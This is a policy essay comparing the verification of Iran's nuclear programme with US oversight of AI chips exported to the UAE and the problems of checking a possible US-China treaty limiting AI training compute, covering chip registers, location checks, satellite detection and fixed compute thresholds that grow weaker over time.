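The conflict between transparency and security is unusually severe here. An inspector who confirms that 200 kilograms of uranium survive in a particular tunnel also confirms a target for attack. The IAEA keeps much of its information confidential, but it reports its main findings to a board that includes the United States. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that the United States has also offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear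 programme, and that Iran complained to the agency about the offer. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reported that talk of new strikes was growing in mid-November.

The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that openness is the surest protection against attack. Iran has reason to doubt this, since Israel attacked in June 2025 while inspectors were in the country and had verified nearly all of the uranium enriched to 60%. But Iran had withheld answers about undeclared sites for years and had made far more highly enriched uranium than it could explain. The EU told the Board in September that there was "no credible civilian justification" for the stock (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)*, 2026).

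Iran's security concerns also justify less than it claims. The location of the Isfahan plant could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how a visit to a small research reactor in Tehran would reveal a new target. The IAEA has offered to take Iran's concerns into account. For the Isfahan plant, it proposed starting with the design documents at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, without going to the site. Iran did not take up the offer.

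In the November report Grossi encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors to return. On 15 November Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. Three days later Grossi told the Board that the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters).

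Iran then added another condition. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of the bombed sites while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to the Jewish Press editorial of 2 December. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but the agency has not condemned the United States or Israel by name.

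## American AI chips in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is importing American AI chips under an arrangement much looser than a nuclear safeguards agreement. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and UAE governments announced an AI Acceleration Partnership. They planned a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and the UAE would get wider access to advanced chips. The Cipher Brief reported that, according to the White House, the UAE promised in return strict safeguards to prevent the technology from being diverted and to control who could use it.

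The partnership was nonbinding, and the governments announced it before settling the details, including the security provisions. According to *National-Security Concerns Tie Up Trump’s U.A.E. Chips Deal*, a July 2025 Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, the UAE would receive hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over several years. Most would go to American companies running data centres there, and roughly 20% would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, chairs G42. Core42 is G42's cloud-computing division.

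The United States checks on the chips under its own export law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. No international inspectors are involved. The United States can also stop supplying the chips, a power the IAEA never had over Iran's centrifuges.

### Who controls what

A missile base has one host. In an Emirati data centre full of American chips, several parties control different things.

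| Part of the data centre | Who controls it | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land, power and air defence | Emirati authorities | Cut the electricity, restrict entry, defend the site |
| Buildings | G42 on the new campus; some cloud companies at their own sites | Decide who comes in and what goes out |
| Chips | American companies at the sites they run; G42 and Core42 for their own share | Install, move or switch off the hardware |
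| Cloud software | Mostly American companies | Admit or block remote users and see what they use |
| Export permission | BIS | Approve or refuse further chips |

Stargate UAE, the first large project on the campus, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The chips and much of the software that runs on them are American, as the business news outlet EnterpriseAM points out. An American operator's staff can see who is using its machines, and they face prosecution at home if they knowingly break export law. Their access is better than what most arms inspectors get, but it doesn't extend to the machines that G42 runs for itself.

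Data centres in the UAE are exposed to military attack, which legal control of the chips can't prevent. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE and damaged two of the company's data-centre zones there. In September Amazon said it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only in one of those zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck another Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, because it helped provide intelligence to the US military. Amazon could control its software and BIS could control its chip supply, but neither ran the air defences that the sites depended on for their safety.

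Damage also makes chips harder to count. After a strike, a dishonest operator could report stolen chips as destroyed, and inspectors would have to search the debris for serial numbers. The July 2026 rule that widened the UAE's access to chips sets no standard for how well a site is defended.

### The checks before July 2026

Until July 2026, companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. BIS could refuse an application, limit the quantity or attach conditions. For example, when the Biden administration approved a shipment for a Microsoft facility there, it planned to bar Chinese officials and people under sanctions from accessing the site, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*.

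Licensing also gave officials a chance to slow the new partnership. In the summer of 2025, some of them feared that China would get access to the chips and discussed excluding G42. At that point, the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any chips for the company.

The US Commerce Department reversed its position in November 2025 and allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department first pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, and it made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. By July 2026 it had received only a "first batch", and nobody had disclosed how many chips that included.

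BIS created the Data Center Validated End-User programme in 2024. A data-centre operator that passed a single vetting could import chips without a licence for each purchase. In return, it had to send BIS regular reports and let American officials review its sites. Of the checks available under export law, this came closest to routine inspection.

The programme's rules and the general licensing rules were public. Individual licences are confidential under American law, so outsiders know that the November 2025 approvals had security and reporting conditions but not what those conditions were. The details of the UAE's promises are just as unclear. In August 2026 two senior Democrats on foreign affairs, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement with the UAE on diversion or export controls. Their letter, released by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's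 office (2026), suggests that even they had not seen any such text.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS changed the UAE's status on 10 July 2026 and published the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in the Federal Register four days later. It did not invite public comment first, which the law does not require for export controls.

American export rules sort countries into groups. The UAE had been in D:3 and D:4, the groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, respectively. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it to A:5, the group for close export-control partners. Under the rules BIS was enforcing, that move alone would have let almost anyone in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS therefore kept a licence requirement for the UAE and exempted the recipients on a new list, Supplement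 No. 8.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | BIS intends to review licence applications favourably |
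| Anyone else | No | Can apply for a licence or ask to join the list |

Unlike G42 and Core42, the government agencies and the eight American companies can also use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many military and dual-use goods.

A shipment qualifies for the chip exemption only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The list approves companies rather than locations. It has an address column, but the entries for G42 and Core42 contain only the word "reserved". Under New START, a missile at the wrong base was evidence of a problem, but the public list provides no basis for treating chips in an unexpected G42 building the same way.

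A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role.

### Becoming a US company

BIS gave G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies". The published rule gives that date both times it states the deadline. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) also gives 6 April, but another law firm's summary, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), gives 10 April.

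The two passages also differ on how G42 and Core42 can keep their authorisation. Under the explanatory preamble, they must apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by then. The note attached to the list, which is part of the regulation, ends their authorisation on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and does not mention becoming American. Read literally, the note means that G42 could move its headquarters to Texas and still lose the exemption if BIS did nothing, or stay Emirati and keep it if BIS extended it.

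Neither passage defines "US company". G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. Export-control lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, another Wall Street Journal article, carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that Emirati officials had indicated that G42 would become mostly American-owned. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the company.

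The definition matters for verification. If American owners ran G42, US authorities could demand its records and question its managers. Reregistering the company in Delaware with the same people in charge would change much less. Real American control would hurt G42's business, however, because it sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data beyond the reach of American law.

### What went with the licences

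The UAE's promises stayed in place throughout, but the US government had fewer ways to check on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the July change, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. It also says the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its spending on AI at home with investment in American data centres.

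| Check | Under licences | For companies on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Government review before export | Yes | No |
| Limit on quantity | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 | None in the rule |
| Security and reporting conditions | Yes, but unpublished | None specific to the UAE in the rule |
| Site reviews | A duty for operators in the Validated End-User programme | None in the rule |
| Bans on certain Chinese and military uses | Yes | Yes |
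| American export control officer in the UAE | Yes | Yes |

BIS expected the rule to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single approval could cover tens of thousands of chips. Each application also gave BIS a chance to ask what had happened to the previous shipment. The rule does not address the conditions on chips that G42 had already received, but those may have lapsed too, because the general export regulations usually end a licence's conditions once the same item can be shipped without a licence.

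Like the Validated End-User programme, the new list lets a named company import chips without separate licences. Unlike the programme, it does not require reports and site reviews in exchange, though private contracts or unpublished agreements may still require them. BIS abolished the programme in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Being on the list does not override the rules on end use. An exporter still needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chips are for a company with its headquarters in China. It also needs one if the chips will be used to train AI models for such a company and the models are for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Exporters must still keep records and screen their customers.

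These duties left a gap for rented computing power. BIS had long advised that renting it out was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Abu Dhabi that it could not legally buy, unless the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far fewer than the 35,000 newer chips approved for G42. An operator cannot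 avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centres. If an operator refuses to give a supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows a licence is required.

The November rule preserves the UAE's exemptions, and other Emirati buyers now get a presumption of approval for licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But the data-centre control also applies to companies on the list. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the control has no exception for American operators. It also questions whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate remote access, since the agency had earlier backed a bill to grant it that authority, which Congress has not passed.

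BIS restored a restriction but not the inspections. Suppliers learn about a data centre's customers mainly from the data centre itself, much as an arms inspector starts from the host's declaration. The new rule does not provide for site visits to check the customer list against the machines.

In the UAE, the United States chose to give up some of its own checks, whereas Russia and Iran shut out inspectors whom other parties wanted to send. The promise not to divert chips still covers the same conduct, but the United States is now less likely to notice a violation.

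### The case for the change and the case against

The administration's main argument for allowing the chip exports is the US alliance with the UAE. The UAE carried out dozens of air strikes against Iran in 2026, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States had already named it a Major Defense Partner in 2024, a status that only India shares. Export licences could also take months, and some officials worried that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, would sell its own chips to the Gulf while American companies waited.

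Supporters can also point out that American companies will run most of the chips and that the end-use rules will still apply. BIS has an export control officer in the country and considers the UAE's own export-control system effective. These points are stronger for a Microsoft or Oracle data centre than for the chips that G42 runs itself.

POLITICO reported in July 2026 that Commerce Department staff had warned of major security risks and that the White House went ahead anyway. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the report in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), which describes warnings that the technology could reach China. The staff's analysis is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained evidence of diversion or a judgement that the safeguards were too weak. Warren added that the UAE is the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the international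 export-control regimes, and that it has long been a hub for smuggling controlled goods to China and the Middle East.

G42's history gives critics a more specific reason for concern. In 2022 American intelligence agencies learned that G42 had given Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. The technology included software for optimising the missiles' flight. The report relied on unnamed sources and is not evidence that G42 has diverted American chips, but if it is true, it is a good reason not to rely on G42's word alone. Park says the company has since divested from Huawei.

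Critics also point to a deal made four days before Trump's second inauguration, when Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, citing press reports, put the family's share of the proceeds at about $187 million. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the defence that Trump's assets are in a trust his children manage, but this does little to answer the complaint, because two of his sons co-founded the company.

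The timing does not prove that the investment influenced the rule. By July the UAE had been fighting alongside the United States, which could explain the decision on its own. Democrats said they would investigate if they won Congress, and they take control of both houses in January 2027.

The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* makes a different objection, that American companies could build large data centres in many allied countries that are more reliable. The attacks on Amazon give this objection some support. But EnterpriseAM's sources expect construction to continue because the Gulf has cheap energy, available land and plenty of capital.

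### What outsiders can tell about diversion

The IAEA can start an account of a country's uranium with the opening stock and the amounts that came in. Outsiders have no comparable figures for G42's chips. The November 2025 approval allowed up to 35,000, the size of the first batch is secret, and since July 2026 the company has been able to buy more without asking permission. Satellite photographs can show that a data centre exists but not whether all of its chips are still inside.

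Estimates of smuggling don't settle the question either. The research group Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. That estimate is imprecise and covers all routes into China. The suspicious sites that former Commerce officials described to CBS were in Southeast Asia.

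The same officials said the department did little with the evidence it had. It went more than a year without adding a company to the Entity List, the main American export blacklist. If smugglers noticed, the threat of losing access to chips would have deterred them less, in the UAE as well as in Asia.

None of these reports identifies a chip that reached the UAE under the partnership and then went to China. That is only mildly reassuring, because few chips had reached G42 before July 2026 and the public would not see the reports on those chips. BIS may know more from those reports, its officer in the country and American intelligence.

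A Chinese company could also benefit without any chip leaving Abu Dhabi, by renting time on the servers or by getting a model that someone else had trained there. Location checks built into chips, the aim of the Chip Security Act, would not detect either. The best evidence would be the operators' records of their customers and workloads, but outsiders cannot see them.

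## Counting chips and finding data centres under a US-China limit

The United States can threaten to stop selling AI chips to the UAE, but that threat would carry less weight with China, which is building its own chips. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would still control its own factories and data centres. As of December 2026, no treaty limits either country's compute. The two governments have a dialogue on AI, are setting up a channel for reporting incidents, and have given spoken assurances that humans will stay in control.

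### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a follow-up in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with an unusual ability to break into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

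On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and Chinese governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. Their summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the governments agreed to keep talking and to create the channel (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In November, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

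Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Until they agree on a threshold, each government can decide for itself what counts as an incident and stay silent without breaking any rule.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That aim is broader than the agreement Bessent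 described and less clearly a promise. Neither account explains what a "major" operation is or how much the human has to do. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### A draft to work from

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with article-by-article commentary. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, so it sets low limits. The drafters acknowledge that governments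 do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

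The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, so the draft would forbid training on a scale that companies had already passed by 2025. Other proposals allow more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. One proposes a ban starting at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, so the loosest limits are a thousand times the strictest.

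Under MIRI's draft, each government would have 120 days to find its clusters above the 16-chip threshold and gather them at declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Each government would give a new international technical body a register of its chips by type, location and serial number, update it every 90 days, and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had watched its destruction. Such a rule would have prevented much of the trouble Iraq faced after it secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991. Inspectors would stay at the declared sites, with cameras and sensors, and if they could not establish what the chips were doing, the host would have to switch the chips off.

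The United States and China would make up the Executive Council, at least at first, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement but would have no vote unless the council admitted them. If a country tried to build superintelligent AI anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in one place are easier to disable. But a government that saw American and Israeli aircraft bomb Iran's declared nuclear sites might regard the register as a target list. This objection is stronger for smaller data centres, whose locations a rival would learn only from the register, than for the largest ones, which it can already find by satellite.

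### Counting operations

The compute used in a training run is

C = N × R × U × T

where N is the number of chips, R is the number of operations each can do per second, U is the share of that speed the run achieves and T is its length in seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them do 4 × 10^18 per second and need 25 million seconds, or some 289 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000 chips the same run takes 29 days.

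Inspectors can count the chips (N) and look up their peak speed (R), but the figure for utilisation (U) comes from the host's own records. Inspectors can avoid relying on those records by assuming that the chips ran at full speed the whole time. On that assumption, 10,000 H100s could do at most 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, so inspectors could rule out a run of 10^26 operations however inaccurate the host's logs were. An accurate count of operations would allow a tighter limit, and engineers have proposed chips that tally their own. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds no working prototype secure enough for this. He cites an estimate that development would take between 18 months and four years, and wide deployment another four years.

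The parties could also dispute how to count operations. Chips such as the H100 work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer might claim that an 8-bit operation should count as half. MIRI's draft prevents this by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. However, its definitions do not specify whether ten rounds of further training on one model, each just below 10^23 FLOP, count as one banned run or ten permitted ones. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds, but they would first have to establish that the agreement's wording allows it.

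### Following chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of a compute limit into three problems: stopping declared sites from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a declared site, and finding existing chips that nobody declared.

Inspectors could probably track new chips, because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through packaging to installation. Under MIRI's draft, any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

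Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty's monitoring of missile factories as a precedent. But an SS-20 missile could leave the Votkinsk factory only in a large railcar, while a worker could carry an AI chip out in a bag. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips on the production line, where the host's industrial secrets are.

Chinese factories make this harder, because the more chips China makes for itself, the less the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC show about its total. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, while it built up its own production, though he thought it was many years behind (The Straits Times). Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so their confidence about new chips rests partly on the assumption that each host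 counts honestly.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, studied ways to enforce American export rules. Many of these methods would also suit a treaty. They rate paper trails as weak evidence because chips often pass through several resellers and documents are easy to forge. They rate physical inspection highly, but a determined host can still fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by switching machines on and verifying the chips' identities electronically.

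Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that inspectors pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send in those chips, for example to an American embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the extra work would be small. In one study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, the operator replaced about 0.45% of them a year. By the sampling formula, if 1% of registered chips had been moved elsewhere, inspectors who requested 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip, as long as the owner could not retrieve it in time. The inspectors would never have to enter the host's building, but they could only request chips that are in the register.

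### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can also test a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within t seconds is at most

d = c × t / 2

from the server, where c is the speed of light. An answer within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 kilometres. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. According to figures that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop, and a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

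A host can delay a chip's replies, but that only makes the chip look further away. Making it look closer is harder. Practical systems may assume that messages travel at ordinary internet speeds, so a host with an unusually direct private line could make a chip look closer than it is. The host could also take over one of the trusted servers. A chip that is in a crate or switched off does not reply.

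This method suits export controls better than a treaty. An American official who wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China can tolerate an error of 100 kilometres. Under a US-China limit, chips could legally be in both countries and the violation would be keeping them in the wrong building, so inspectors would need a timing server inside or very near each declared site.

A verifier also has to confirm the chip's identity. Nvidia's chips are identified by secret keys stored in the hardware, and a state with good laboratory equipment might extract a key and give it to a decoy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes using the chip's physical quirks instead. A program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it, and that order serves as a fingerprint.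 Each test starts from a new random number that changes the race, so the host cannot replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, with two starting numbers and ten runs of each. They kept eight runs per chip as a reference and tried to match the other two. Matching a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

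The result is promising but small. If 1.2% of checks failed on a register of a million chips, each round would produce 12,000 false alarms, so repeated runs would be essential. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints survive years of use, transport or changes in temperature, or that a host cannot simulate them. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of even a hundredth of a second in that time is enough to hide a move of 1,500 kilometres.

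In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a bill in September. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again. Even as law, it would apply only to chips exported from the United States, so it would give Washington no information about chips made in China and Beijing no way to check chips in America.

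### Finding sites that nobody declared

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by what they require of the suspected state. Some need little or no access to its territory, some need its permission, and some depend on rules about hardware. An inspecting party looking for a hidden site must start with methods that do not need the state's permission.

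Satellites are the most useful of these methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. A site of that size usually has an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth of that size is harder to identify because it can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets.

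The 10-megawatt figure comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies to hosts that are not trying to hide anything, and newer chips do more work with the same power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to hide.

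How much this matters depends on the limit that inspectors are trying to enforce. The times below assume 40% utilisation, as before.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Visibility from orbit without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Obvious |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | Usually detectable |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Resembles other commercial buildings |
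| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | None |

Satellites work fairly well for checking a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a cluster too small to notice would need most of a year or longer to exceed it. They don't work well for MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, or in 12 days on Scher and colleagues' less cautious assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Their appendix therefore sets the deadline for finding a cluster at roughly the time the cluster would need to reach the limit: one day for 10,000 chips, ten days for 1,000 and 100 days for 100. It allows two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, even though the treaty text requires governments to register them within 120 days.

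Electricity records could narrow the search. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock, and the world may have 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training. The host's own utilities also keep the records. Transmission lines are better evidence because satellites can see them. MIRI's draft imagines inspectors visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

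Sales records can show how many chips are unaccounted for, even when they cannot show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch located only 15% of them, but it searched public sources for large data centres, and a government could find more. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner, and this is the group American inspectors would most want to break down by owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to reduce the unexplained total to around a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is high, since a million H100s in one place could reach 10^26 FLOP in three days.

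Building a secret data centre takes electricians, cooling engineers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed more of the Soviet germ-weapons programme than satellites had, so protecting whistleblowers deserves as much attention as sensors. Whistleblowing works less well against small sites, because fewer people know about them.

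A tip or a satellite image would still have to lead to an inspection. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in some ways theirs are tougher. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the order, while the convention allows as long as five days. Foreign officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the convention requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection, whereas the draft requires every council member's consent to hold one, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The suspected country must also approve the inspectors. Each side could treat a veto as a warning sign, but an honest host with secrets to protect might also veto an inspection.

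### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Even if inspectors found every chip, a limit written as a fixed number would cover less each year as training became more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that g is about 3, so after two years the same capability needs a ninth of the compute. A model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today is well over MIRI's limit. In two years a developer could train its equal with 10^24 and comply.

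At that rate, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would fit under the limit in a little over four years. The estimate comes from a 2024 study of earlier models, so progress may be faster now. If g were 10, that would take two years. Progress also comes in jumps, and by the same study's estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving in compute by itself. A limit on training also does not cover improvements from running a finished model for longer.

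The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that the act lets officials update this threshold but contains no formula for doing so. The act also relies on the compute figures that companies report, with no independent technical check.

One remedy is to write a falling threshold into the agreement. For example, the limit could automatically drop to a third of its value every year. If training efficiency actually improved fivefold a year, the limit would still weaken, but much more slowly than a fixed one. After two years, developers could legally train models that had once required 2.8 times the original limit, compared with 25 times under a fixed limit. If efficiency improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, the limit would start to ban harmless work.

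A falling threshold also makes inspection harder. Inspectors who need to find clusters of 10,000 chips this year would need to find clusters of about 1,100 in two years, which are too small for satellites to help much. MIRI's 16-chip threshold would fall to five chips after one year and to less than one H100 after three. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of enforcement.

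Scher and colleagues would instead try to stop training methods and AI chips from becoming more efficient, by banning research into both. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Supervised training runs could use only approved techniques, so a new technique would be evidence of banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. The research ban would also restrict far more people than a limit on large data centres would.

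### Who may change the number

The other remedy is to let a technical body adjust the threshold as evidence comes in. Under MIRI's draft, this body would have good evidence because it could test the models trained under its supervision and see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Its head could change the threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous.

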